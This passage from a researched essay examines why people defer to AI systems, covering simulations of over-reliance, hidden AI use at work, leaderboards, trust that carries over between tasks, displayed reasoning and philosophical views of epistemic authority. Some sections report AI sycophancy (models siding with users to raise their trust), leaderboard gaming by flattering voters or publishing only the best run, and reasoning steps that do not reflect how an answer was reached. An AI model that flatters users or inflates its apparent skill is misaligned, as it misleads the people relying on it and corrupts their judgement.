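$$U_{\text{check}} = P_C + \tfrac{1}{2}P_P(1+m) + P_W\,k\,p - c_a - c_v$$

Here $p$ is her chance of succeeding alone, $m$ is how well she can improve a partly correct answer, and $k$ is her chance of spotting a wrong one. $c_s$, $c_a$ and $c_v$ are the effort of solving the task, using the AI and checking its answer. She usually picks the most valuable option. Her chance of picking an option is proportional to $\exp(\theta U)$, where $\theta$ is her decisiveness. Biswas sets $\theta$ to 10.

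For example, if she expects 50% of answers to be correct, 20% partly correct and 30% wrong, her trust is 0.6. With $p = 0.4$, $m = k = 0.5$, $c_s = 0.1$, $c_a = 0$ and $c_v = 0.15$, accepting is worth 0.60, checking 0.56 and working alone 0.30. She will then accept the answer unchecked 58% of the time and check it 39% of the time.

After each task, a person updates her belief about how good the AI is. If she checked the answer, she learns how good it was. If she accepted it unchecked, she gets weaker evidence that makes the AI look better than it is. People who don't check are therefore slow to discover that an AI is poor.

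Biswas then lets people learn from each other's experience. This makes their levels of trust more alike but barely changes the average. Biswas proves this for a simpler rule, in which each person moves part of the way towards a weighted average of other people's trust:

$$\tau_i' = (1-\lambda)\,\tau_i + \lambda \sum_j W_{ij}\,\tau_j$$

If everyone's opinion carries the same total weight, average trust cannot change. When two salespeople with trust of 0.9 and 0.3 each move a quarter of the way towards the other, they end up at 0.75 and 0.45, and the average is still 0.6. In the simulation, over-reliance was worst on hard tasks with a poor AI, and there it stayed at 0.30 to 0.31 whether contacts were spread at random or concentrated on a few well-connected people. This measure counts each wrong answer that someone accepts unchecked as 1 and each partly correct one as ½.

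The average can change if some people have more influence than others. If the salesman with trust of 0.9 ignores his colleague, who still moves towards him, the average rises to 0.675. Biswas simulated this by letting people pass on their opinions instead of their experiences. When the best-connected people began with high trust, they raised the group's final trust only from 0.530 to 0.549. When they began with low trust, they reduced it to 0.455, and over-reliance fell from about 0.30 to 0.27. The sceptics changed behaviour more because they got people who had been accepting answers to check them, while most people the enthusiasts influenced were already accepting answers. This simulation is the part of the model closest to prestige, with well-connected people in place of respected ones.

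Over-reliance rose sharply only when Biswas added social proof, which makes accepting an unchecked answer more attractive when a person's contacts have just done so. The value of accepting rises by $s\pi$, where $\pi$ is the share of contacts who accepted an unchecked answer on the last task and $s$ is the strength of social proof. In the illustrative case, if $s$ is 0.3 and 60% of her contacts did so, accepting is worth 0.78 instead of 0.60. Her chance of accepting an unchecked answer rises from 58% to 89%, and her chance of checking falls to 10%. Each person who accepts an unchecked answer also raises $\pi$ for their own contacts on the next task. Across the simulated population, over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51, and the share of answers that people checked fell from 29% to less than 1%.

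In this simulation, social proof changes the value of accepting an answer but not $\tau$, so people accept more answers without thinking any better of the AI. The rise in over-reliance is therefore not an effect of prestige. Biswas also chose the strength of social proof rather than measuring it in real people, so the model shows only that social proof could produce widespread over-reliance. Over-reliance depended heavily on the task and the AI. Without social proof, over-reliance with a poor AI was about 0.02 on the easiest tasks and 0.38 on the hardest, but with a good AI it was 0.16 on the hardest tasks.

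Biswas tried three remedies, starting from a population in which unchecked use was visible and $s$ was 0.3:

| Change | Over-reliance | Answers checked | Average loss compared with best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 4% | 0.22 |
| Make checking visible | 0.00 | 100% | 0.07 |
| Reduce social proof to 60% of its strength | 0.39 | 17% | 0.20 |
| Make checking cheaper | – | 12% | 0.24 |

Making checking visible works by the same feedback in reverse, as people who see others check become more likely to check. But the comparison favours this remedy because Biswas gave visible checking a strength of 1.0, more than three times that of visible unchecked use. Weaker versions produced only a partial recovery. If people copy a colleague's unchecked use more readily than her checking, the benefit could be much smaller.

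### When a group could get stuck

Social proof might also trap a group in over-reliance. Biswas examines this with a simpler version of the model that has only two options, accepting unchecked and being careful. Let $c$ be the advantage of being careful before anyone considers what others do. The share of people who accept unchecked, $u$, settles where

$$u = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta (su - c)}}$$

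When one more person in a hundred accepts the AI's output without checking it, the share who do so next time rises by $\theta s\,u(1-u)$ percentage points. This rise is largest at $u = 0.5$, where it equals $\theta s/4$. If the rise never exceeds 1, each change leads to a smaller one, and the group settles at the same point wherever it starts. The group can therefore have two stable states only if $\theta s$ is greater than 4.

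With decisiveness of 10 and social proof of 0.6, $\theta s$ is 6, so the condition holds. But $c$ must also lie in the right range, whose limits come from the two values of $u$ at which the feedback is exactly 1:

$$u_\pm = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 \pm \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{4}{6}}\right) \approx 0.79 \text{ and } 0.21$$

$$c_\pm = s\,u_\pm - \frac{1}{\theta}\ln\frac{u_\pm}{1-u_\pm} \approx 0.34 \text{ and } 0.26$$

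Two stable states therefore exist only if the advantage of care is between about 0.26 and 0.34. At 0.30, an office could settle with either 7% or 93% of its staff accepting answers unchecked, depending on how many did so at the start. Whatever the starting share, about 98% would end up accepting answers unchecked at 0.20, and about 2% would at 0.40.

The full simulation showed no such lock-in. Populations that began with low trust ended in the same state as those that began with high trust at every strength of social proof, even when Biswas tripled decisiveness to 30. Biswas attributes this to chance, differences between people, and the way the advantage of care keeps changing as people learn. So if the model is right, checking should decline gradually as social proof grows and recover if social proof weakens. This differs from how influence snowballs among people, where an early leader tends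 to stay ahead.

### What people can see of each other's AI use

People in the simulation see correctly who checked the AI's answer and who simply accepted it, but in an office the two may look the same. The trainee sees a salesman glance at the system and write down a price, but doesn't see that he inspected the van that morning. She may conclude that he trusts the system completely. If people usually check in private, they will seem to their colleagues to rely on AI more blindly than they do.

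People also hide their AI use, often with good reason. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. Employees expected others to see them as lazier and less competent for getting help from AI than for getting it elsewhere, and they were right. In *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), the researchers note that people who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often in a task with real consequences for the participants. Reif told PsyPost that the idea came from employees who hesitated to use AI because of what others might think, not because of problems with its output.

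In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), engineers reviewed identical computer code. Those who believed the code's author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. These groups have more reason to hide their AI use, so the people a newcomer sees using AI may not be typical of AI users.

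Seeing others rely on AI may make people rely on it more, but concern about how others see them can make them rely on it less. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), the control group followed the AI's recommendations 44% of the time. Participants with a reason to care how others saw them followed the recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and did worse at the task as a result. Nothing material depended on what others thought of them.

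When people hide their AI use, it can distort comparisons between AI and human experts more than comparisons between AI systems. If 600 people in a profession rely on AI system A and 400 on system B, and half of each group hide it, a newcomer sees 300 and 200, so A still leads by three to two. But a human expert with 300 open followers seems as popular as A, although A has twice as many. With a prestige sensitivity of 2.76 and equal distance, A would have been nearly seven times as likely as the expert to attract the newcomer if everyone had been open. Secrecy may therefore slow the shift from human experts to AI without helping less popular AI systems.

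Secrecy can also make a later rise in AI use look faster than it is. The hiring task suggests that people penalise AI use less when they use AI themselves. As more people take it up, existing users may therefore stop hiding their use, and some of the apparent increase would then come from disclosure rather than new use.

Other errors inflate the visible figures. Hale reported that employees exaggerate how much AI has helped them when their bosses reward its use. Companies can also make a tool look popular by changing which tools are available. Soon after the Microsoft study period ended in April 2026, the company announced that most engineers would lose their licences for Claude Code, a rival tool from Anthropic, and told them to move to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their analysis before then because forced switches would have looked like voluntary ones. A new employee who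 counted Copilot CLI users that summer could easily have confused the two.

In an experiment described by Harvard's D^3 Institute, firms also underestimated the share of their competitors using AI or robotics, by about 25 percentage points, and revised their expectations when they learned the true figure. A firm may respond to that figure because it fears falling behind, whatever it thinks of the technology.

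Public leaderboards avoid the problem of secrecy because they rank AI systems without anyone having to admit to using one. Some use test scores, which are a record of past results. Others use the votes of visitors who compare two answers, which makes the ranking a second-order cue. Developers have a strong incentive to rank higher on either kind, and can do so without making a better system. Where visitors vote, a system can gain votes by flattering them. On either kind, a developer could enter ten equally good versions of a system and publish only the best result. If chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the published score will be about 15 points too high on average.

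A misleading ranking can influence many people at once, and their choices may then seem to confirm it. For example, a trainee at a dealership might read that an AI system tops a leaderboard, notice that all her colleagues use it, and count these as two separate reasons to trust it. But if her colleagues chose the system because of the leaderboard, their choice isn't a separate reason.

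## Can AI gain standing without the skill to match?

A leaderboard ranks AI systems on particular tasks, but people who see it may trust the top system with everything else too. If the system lacks the skill for those other tasks, it has standing it hasn't earned. A system can also gain unearned standing by showing the usual signs of skill, such as a fluent explanation, or by telling its users that they are right.

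### Respect earned in another field

Henrich and Gil-White were inconsistent about whether a great hunter's influence should stop at hunting. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, put the question to 397 people with a version of their earlier quiz, in which players could copy each other's answers on geography, art, languages and the weights of objects. On the first 60 questions, anyone who asked for help saw the others' scores on the current topic. On the last 40, they had to choose between two kinds of information about the others, and the choice differed between groups:

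| Choice on the last 40 questions | Estimated chance of choosing the first kind | Questions on which people copied |
|---|---|---|
| Times copied on this topic, or on another topic | 95% | 18% |
| Times copied on this topic, or on all topics | 94% | 20% |
| Times copied on all topics, or on another topic | 92% | 14% |
| Times copied on another topic, or a random ID number | 89% | 7% |

People mostly wanted to know whom others had copied on the same topic. When they couldn't find out, they preferred to know who was popular overall rather than who was popular on a different topic. They preferred popularity on a different topic to a random number, but they copied much less when it was the best information available.

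Using respect earned on another topic was reasonable, because people who scored well on one topic tended to score well on the rest. Correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.55 between topics and from 0.47 to 0.71 within a topic. If anything, participants relied too little on prestige from other topics. They nearly always chose the count for the topic over the overall count, even though the overall count drew on four times as many questions and overall scores predicted later geography scores better than earlier geography scores did (0.59 against 0.47).

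This fits poorly with the idea that people follow the famous on any subject. Brand and colleagues suggest that people may do this when they can't tell subjects apart. Someone who knows little science might take a physics question to a biologist, while another scientist would look for a physicist. The quiz labelled its topics and let everyone try them, which made the differences obvious. Even small children notice such differences. In an experiment by Chudek and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds copied an adult's choice of object if bystanders had watched that adult choose objects, but not if bystanders had watched the adult choose food.

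### Trusting one system with many tasks

AI users often lack the information that the quiz players wanted most. They hear that everyone uses ChatGPT, but seldom that everyone uses it for a particular task, such as answering questions about tenancy law. They also have less reason to assume that skill at one task goes with skill at another. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that a month later, seven chatbots gave wrong or outdated answers to 14% of questions about voting logistics. OpenAI's ChatGPT was wrong on about one in ten. We would expect a person who could solve such advanced mathematics problems to get a polling deadline right, or at least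 look it up.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people judge an AI afresh when it moves to a new task. Its 240 American participants used one simulated assistant to find grammar errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures, in random order. The assistant was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions. Participants did ten trials of each task and saw the right answer after every trial.

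Participants carried part of their rating of the AI's accuracy from one task into the next. For every 10 points higher they rated it at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who rated the AI at 80% at the end of a task would therefore start the next one with a rating 12 to 16 points above that of someone who ended at 40%.

Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. Participants could not have known that the AI's skills were unrelated, and a company that makes a system good at one thing has often made it good at others. Some people may also rate any AI highly on every task, which would produce a similar pattern without any carry-over. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but may not have fully removed this problem.

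Carry-over matters more if people are slow to correct it. Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but by only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, prescribes. Imagine that the trainee takes a tenancy dispute to the system that has priced her vans so well. She expects its legal answers to be right 80% of the time, and she is as sure of this as if she had already seen ten of them. If only three of its next ten answers are right, Bayes' rule gives

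$$\frac{8 + 3}{10 + 10} = 55\%$$

If her estimate of the AI's accuracy moved half as far, it would end at 67.5%. That could be enough to keep her using the AI, since participants' beliefs about its accuracy were the main influence on whether they let it answer for them.

A single answer changes expectations much less. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tests, on subjects from law to arithmetic. Each person estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and estimated again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the estimate stayed the same. Ten answers may be enough evidence to change someone's opinion of a whole system when one is not.

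When people did generalise, they gave more weight to errors than to successes. A program trained on the judgements estimated the chance of a change at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This often makes sense, because an AI that gets a simple question about colours wrong probably can't do difficult chemistry, but a right answer is very little evidence that it can.

Such reasoning works for people, whose skills usually build on each other, but it can fail for AI. Llama-2, a language model from Meta, worked out a quantity in economics and then got a basic sum wrong. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one puzzle but failed on an almost identical one. In both cases, people who had seen it succeed became more confident that it would answer the second question correctly.

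Vafa and colleagues measured the cost of these mistakes by scoring people's expectations:

$$\text{score} = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the AI answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, $b$ is the person's estimate of the chance that it will, and $\alpha$ is how much more it matters to doubt a wrong answer than to trust a right one. The person should use the AI only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. GPT-4 was the most capable of eight systems. It had the best average score when $\alpha$ was 1, which means using the AI whenever it is more likely right than wrong, but the worst when $\alpha$ was 99, which requires 99% confidence.

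The researchers conclude that larger systems can make people overconfident. The evidence is thin, because scores at the strictest setting ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker system. At that setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the questions the AI gets wrong. People would have given either system a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, which is more worrying than the difference of a point or two between the systems. These expectations also came from the trained program, and all eight systems are now old.

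AI systems also seem to share a reputation to some extent, so one system can lose standing through another's mistakes. Biswas and colleagues describe research by Richardson and colleagues in which people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones. In a study by Manoli and colleagues, people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI in general, but they generalised less from a human who did the same. A good reputation may also matter more in some fields than in others. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) cites a comparison of healthcare, finance and law in which the qualities that mattered most to people's trust differed by field.

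These experiments give some support to the prediction that an AI's standing spills over, but participants' trust came from results they had seen themselves, not from learning what others thought of the AI. To test whether prestige spills over, researchers could tell some participants that mathematicians admire a system, then measure how much weight they give its legal advice. Another group would be told the same thing but also shown that the system's mathematical and legal skills were unrelated. If the mathematicians' admiration still affected how much weight that group gave the advice, people would be following prestige even when it wasn't useful evidence.

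### Reasoning on display

Many AI systems write out intermediate steps, called chain-of-thought, before they answer. Users may see the steps, a summary of them, or just a label such as "evaluating". The steps help the system reach better answers, but they don't always reflect how it reached them.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that showing an AI's reasoning steps can encourage deference. Steps that resemble human reasoning make people see the AI as something that thinks. That isn't enough by itself, since people don't defer to everyone who thinks. They defer when they also believe that the AI knows more than they do, and computers' reputation for precision and objectivity encourages that belief. Users may then take success at a narrow task as proof of broad ability, which the researchers call the fallacy of composition.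 For example, a doctor might assume that an AI that is good at finding pneumonia on chest scans will also be good at finding rarer diseases.

The paper is an argument and reports no experiment of its own. In one study it cites, when an AI explanation contradicted known medical facts, some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". It also cites evidence that explanations can raise trust even when their content is random. In skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues, laypeople who saw explanations were more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its wrong advice.

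Research on giving reasons in general is also mixed. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI that argued for its answer was much more persuasive than one that only named it. But Landes and colleagues found that good reasons added little to a bare recommendation about a moral dilemma. Neither team tested the effect of showing intermediate steps.

The theory of prestige suggests why such a display might mislead people. A salesman who can explain in detail why a van is worth £11,000 probably knows about vans, because it is hard to bluff at length in front of colleagues. His explanation is a first-order cue that takes some skill to produce. A language model can write an equally fluent explanation for a wrong price, so the same cue is weaker evidence of its skill. People who are used to judging explanations from other people may take a while to adjust.

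An experimenter could test this by showing trainees the same price for a van with the system's steps for that van, its steps for a different van, or no steps. If the wrong van's steps persuaded them as much as the right van's, the trainees would be responding to the appearance of reasoning.

### Working without supervision

A junior colleague who needs no supervision is usually more skilled than one who has to wait for instructions. People seem to take independence as a sign of skill in AI systems too, even though there it can simply be a setting. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, showed 903 people descriptions of fictional systems that either acted on their own initiative or waited for a person to prompt them. People saw the first kind as more autonomous, and the more autonomous they thought a system was, the more competent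 they thought it was.

The researchers then had 1,040 people play a game for money with a real AI partner. In each of two rounds, both players received ten tokens and could pass some to the other, and each token they passed became five. The AI either made its choice by itself or waited until the participant clicked a button. The button didn't affect how well the AI played, but people rated the independent version's competence at 3.68 out of 5 and the version that waited at 3.36. They still rated the independent version higher after playing both rounds.

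In the first round, people passed more tokens to partners they rated as warm, but competence ratings were associated with the number of tokens passed only in the second round. Passing tokens is a form of cooperation, so the game doesn't show whether people would give more weight to an independent AI's advice. If they would, developers could increase a system's influence by having it act without asking, even if its judgement hadn't improved.

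In another study by McKee and colleagues, 154 people rated well-known AI systems, and they tended to see the higher-status systems as more competent. If people take high status as proof of skill, an AI's status could reinforce itself. But the association was weak, and people may equally have given a system high status because they thought it was competent. When Yanit varied an AI's status by changing its job title, a higher-ranking title made it seem more competent at two tasks but less competent at giving advice on credit scores.

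### The effect of a friendly manner

Friendliness is weaker evidence of skill than a good explanation is, so if the prestige account is right, it should increase an AI's influence less. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found that friendliness could even reduce an AI's influence. Their 407 British participants read about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers and experts who recommended setting money aside for the risks. Participants approved or rejected this budget, then talked to an AI that argued the experts had exaggerated.

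The AI used the same arguments with everyone but varied the presentation. With some people it was warm, praising their questions and adding emojis. With some it explained its points through their job or hobbies. The plain version, which did neither, reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and personal references alone each made the AI less persuasive by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. With both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version.

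Neither warmth nor personal references had a detectable effect on trust. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the plain assistant may have seemed cold but competent, which would suit a question about flood risk, but they did not test this explanation. The experiment measured trust and reliance separately, and the two did not always go together. People who said they were more familiar with AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice.

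In every version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approving it. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people are more likely to defer to an AI than to experts. But the AI spoke last, and no group heard the same arguments from a person. Some participants may have changed their minds only because they had heard the other side. The city was also imaginary, so they had nothing to lose.

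### Polite but unmoved

An AI's standing may also depend on what it does when a user disagrees. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) distinguish six kinds of objection. A user can say that a claim is false, lacks evidence or goes against accepted knowledge, that the AI is incompetent or has no right to advise, or that its advice could do harm. The researchers put 2,310 scripted objections to each of 14 language models and had another AI classify the 32,340 replies. In a sample of 320 replies, that AI's labels matched a human expert's 82% of the time.

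As among people, the systems' courtesy did not mean that they accepted the other side's judgement. They apologised, praised the user or otherwise took the user's side in 85% of replies, but kept their original claim in 65%. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those still kept the claim. A user may therefore wrongly take an apology as a sign that the AI has changed its answer.

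The systems were often right to keep their claims. About 96% of their first answers to factual questions were correct, and the objections came from templates applied whether or not the answer was right. Among people, staying calm and firm under challenge can suggest knowledge, but it is a useful sign only if the person would have given way when wrong. The systems gave too few wrong answers to the factual questions to show whether they would do so. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and a small model from DeepSeek in 40%, so firmness may reflect how a company trained its system more than whether a particular answer is right.

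When users challenged health advice, the systems deferred to an outside authority in 57% of replies, often by recommending a doctor. They did so in 49% of replies about legal advice, but in only 6% about factual questions and 3% about explanations. Sending people to a professional could limit the spillover of trust. However, Alnasser and colleagues classified only replies to objections. A user who accepts the first answer may never see such a referral, and is also the most likely to rely on the AI too much.

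### Flattery in the wrong direction

In prestige theory, learners flatter the person they want to learn from, who has little reason to flatter them back. An AI that flatters its users reverses this, so we might expect them to think less of it, as a trainee surgeon might stop valuing a professor's praise after hearing him praise everyone's stitches.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people trusted a flattering AI more (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). They first measured how often AI systems take the user's side. Across 11 language models, AI endorsed what users had done, or wanted to do, 49% more often than people did. One set of cases consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of these cases, but the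 AI systems sided with the poster in 51% of them.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either supported or criticised what they had done. Those who received support were afterwards 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply.

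In the live chats and in one of the experiments with imagined disputes, people also rated the supportive AI's ability and integrity 6% to 9% higher than the critical AI's, and they were 13% more willing to return to it. Some called it "objective" or "fair", although it only repeated their own view. Because the critical AI told people they were wrong, the comparison doesn't show whether support raised trust or criticism lowered it. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

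Trusting someone who agrees with you can be reasonable. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that she was right in an argument, and thinks her adviser is equally likely to be good, with 90% of its verdicts correct, or poor, with 60% correct. If its errors are independent of hers, a good adviser will agree with her 74% of the time and a poor one 56% of the time. After it agrees, the chance that it is good is

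$$\frac{0.74}{0.74 + 0.56} \approx 57\%$$

If the adviser disagrees, the chance falls to 37%. Disagreement therefore lowers trust in the adviser more than agreement raises it, which is one reason to suspect that criticism accounts for much of the difference in the experiments.

This reasoning depends on the adviser being willing to disagree. If it would have agreed with her whatever she did, its agreement is no evidence of its skill and should leave her estimate at 50%. With people, we can often guess when praise is insincere, because the flatterer wants something. A learner who praises a hunter, for example, hopes for a lesson. A chatbot has no obvious reason to flatter anyone, so users may take its praise as impartial. But its developer has a reason to make it flatter them, since users like agreement and come back for more. In the experiment that measured how objective the adviser seemed,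 flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Some people in that experiment were told that the reply came from a person. They rated the adviser as more trustworthy than did those who thought it was an AI, but the flattery influenced both groups equally. Landes and colleagues found a similar result when they attributed ChatGPT's moral advice to a philosopher. The influence of flattery therefore doesn't seem to depend on any special standing that AI has.

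When Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies, a warm, humanlike style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People responded instead to being told they had acted well. The warm assistant in the flood-barrier experiment praised people's questions but never told them their decision was right, which may be why its praise did so little to raise its standing.

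Participants in the flattery experiments did not see what other people thought of the AI, so their extra trust did not come from prestige. Flattery could lead to prestige if satisfied users return to a flattering system and newcomers notice how popular it is. For example, a flattering system might attract 53% of users and an equally accurate but blunter one 47%. If each new group of users saw only what the last group had chosen, and followed those choices with a prestige sensitivity of 2.76, the flattering system's share would rise to 58%, then 71%, then 93%. Real users would have other information, and no experiment cited here has tracked the effect of flattery across successive groups of users. If this did happen, newcomers would see only that nearly everyone used the system, and could easily conclude that it gave better answers.

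## When deference to AI is justified, and how AI could earn or lose it

A person can be right to follow an AI system even if her reasons for following it are poor. If the trainee copies the pricing system only because her colleagues use it, she may still do better than she would alone. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much weight a person should give to a source that knows more than she does. They mostly considered doctors, scientists and religious leaders, but some have now extended the argument to AI.

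### Replacing one's own reasons

An epistemic authority is a source that a person recognises as much better placed than she is to know about some domain. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them, which philosophers call preemption. If the trainee treated the pricing system as an authority, the rust she had noticed on the van would no longer count towards her belief about its price. Zagzebski thinks a person is justified in doing this when she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out herself.

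The authority need not be a person. Zagzebski counts satellite navigation systems as authorities. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book that first set out Zagzebski's view, Baril notes that thermometers count too.

The main argument for preemption comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined an investor taking advice on whether to sell some shares. It works equally well with vans. Suppose the dealership's system also predicts from service records whether a van has a faulty gearbox. It is right 90% of the time, while the trainee, who takes each van for a drive, is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, she should expect this from 100 vans:

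| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee right | 63 | 7 |
| Trainee wrong | 27 | 3 |

If she always follows the system, she will judge 90 vans correctly. She and the system disagree about 34, and if she keeps her own view on a random quarter of those, she will judge only 85 correctly. Giving her own judgement some weight lowers her accuracy from the system's level towards what she would achieve alone.

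Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, agrees that people should often let an authority's judgement replace their own, but thinks this argument fails to show it. An investor either sells or doesn't, whereas someone forming a belief can also suspend judgement. If the trainee formed no belief about the 34 disputed vans, she would have only 3 false beliefs instead of 10, although she would also give up 27 true ones. If a true belief is worth 1 and a false one costs $k$, following the system on the disputed vans is worth

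$$27 - 7k$$

She should therefore suspend judgement only if a false belief is at least 3.9 times as bad as a true one is good. Zagzebski replies that an authority can suspend judgement too, and that people who especially dislike error may reasonably do so more often. Suspending judgement also isn't always possible. The trainee has to price the van, whereas a doctor who disagrees with an AI about a scan can often order another test.

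Keren's other objection is that a source can be better than oneself and still not be good enough to believe. He imagines a student, Al, who is very likely to get a question wrong and knows that another student, Sue, is only slightly less likely to. Following Sue is Al's best chance of being right, but it doesn't justify him in believing what she says. In *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, Jäger (2022) similarly says that a person who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. This limits what prestige can justify, because even if the most popular AI system is the best one, it may not be accurate enough on a particular subject to believe.

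### Whether an AI can be an authority

On the usual view, an authority knows or understands more than the people who consult it, and knowing something requires believing it. If language models have no beliefs, they can't be authorities. Yet people consult them much as they consult experts, often without understanding how they reach their answers. Mizrahi (2025) explains in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that the philosopher Rico Hauswald sees three ways out of this dilemma: deny that AI can be an authority, accept that it has beliefs, or change the definition of authority. Hauswald chooses the third. On his account, people defer to an AI when they treat its outputs as strong enough signs of the truth to settle what to believe. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably related to the truth.

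Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this makes a tree's rings an authority on its age. That may be a good reason to keep the word "authority" for something else, but a forester who counts 80 rings is still right to believe that the tree is about 80 years old. Bell suggests treating AI systems as if they were human witnesses wherever the differences don't matter. Bell also argues that the evidence people use to choose between experts (their past results, their interests and whether other experts agree) can help people choose between AI systems.

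Others think accuracy isn't enough to justify deference. *Experts or Authorities?* rejects the claim that highly accurate AI systems have genuine expertise and that people are therefore obliged to rely on them. Mizrahi argues that a system that can't take responsibility for what it says doesn't deserve the respect due to an authority. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, go further, arguing that a machine's statements can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

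This seems too strong for someone with a long record to go on. If the trainee had seen the system diagnose 1,000 gearboxes and get 900 right, she would have good reason to believe its next diagnosis, even if nobody took responsibility for it. But most users have no such record. They have more reason to believe an answer if somebody who knows how good the system is will take responsibility for its mistakes.

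### Adding the AI's answer to one's own reasons

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems may be authorities but thinks their answers should not replace a person's own reasons. He argues that the standard objections to such replacement, called preemption, are stronger when the authority is an AI.

One objection is that authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should make a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without giving a reason. Bocheński could not tell whether the instructor had considered and rejected his reasons or had never thought of them. Lange expects AI users to assume that a very accurate system must already have considered whatever they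 know.

Another objection is that people can choose the wrong authorities. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey points out that someone raised among extremists will probably choose extremists as authorities, and that preemption then leaves them no way to correct their beliefs. Jäger replies that extremists aren't authorities if an authority has to actually know more than its followers, not just seem to. This defends the definition but doesn't help the followers, who have only their own opinions to go on. Someone who chose an AI system because it was popular has a similar problem. Lange thinks the problem is worse with AI, which can influence what people see without their noticing and shows few signs of failure, such as hesitation or self-doubt. Some systems do state how confident they are, though, and most of Li and Steyvers's participants learned to use an AI's stated confidence even when it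 was too high or too low.

Lange also worries that people will give up good reasons and get none in return. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an AI's unexplained diagnosis no longer understands why she believes it. This is a loss if she wants to understand the case, but it doesn't make the diagnosis less likely to be right. Her patient would presumably care more about whether the diagnosis is correct than whether she can explain it.

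On the view that Lange prefers, which philosophers call the total evidence view, the AI's answer is one reason among others, although it may be a very strong one. Users should defer to an AI authority unless one of four conditions holds:

| Reason to withhold deference | Example from the dealership |
|---|---|
| The question is outside the AI's tested domain | The system has a good record with vans, but the trainee asks about a vintage motorcycle |
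| There is evidence of bias or recurring errors | It keeps overpricing diesel vans |
| An equally reliable person or AI disagrees | A dealer with just as good a record values the van at £9,000 |
| The user knows something the AI may not have considered | The trainee can smell damp in the back |

In practice, this is closer to preemption than it sounds, because users defer when none of the conditions holds. Zagzebski also allows exceptions. She says a church member may conclude that her church is no more likely than she is to be right about a particular teaching, although doing this often would weaken her general trust in the church. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower form of preemption that permits disagreement in limited cases. Lackey, in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, argues that neither always adding an authority's view to one's own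 reasons nor always replacing them with it is a good policy.

The two views still differ when there is no exception to make. In the gearbox example, a trainee who weighs all her evidence will follow the system on every van they disagree about, as she would under preemption, because it is right about 27 of those 34. But she will be only about 79% confident in those cases, compared with about 95% when she and the system agree, since they are right about 63 of those 66 vans. If its judgement replaces hers completely, she will be 90% confident in both cases.

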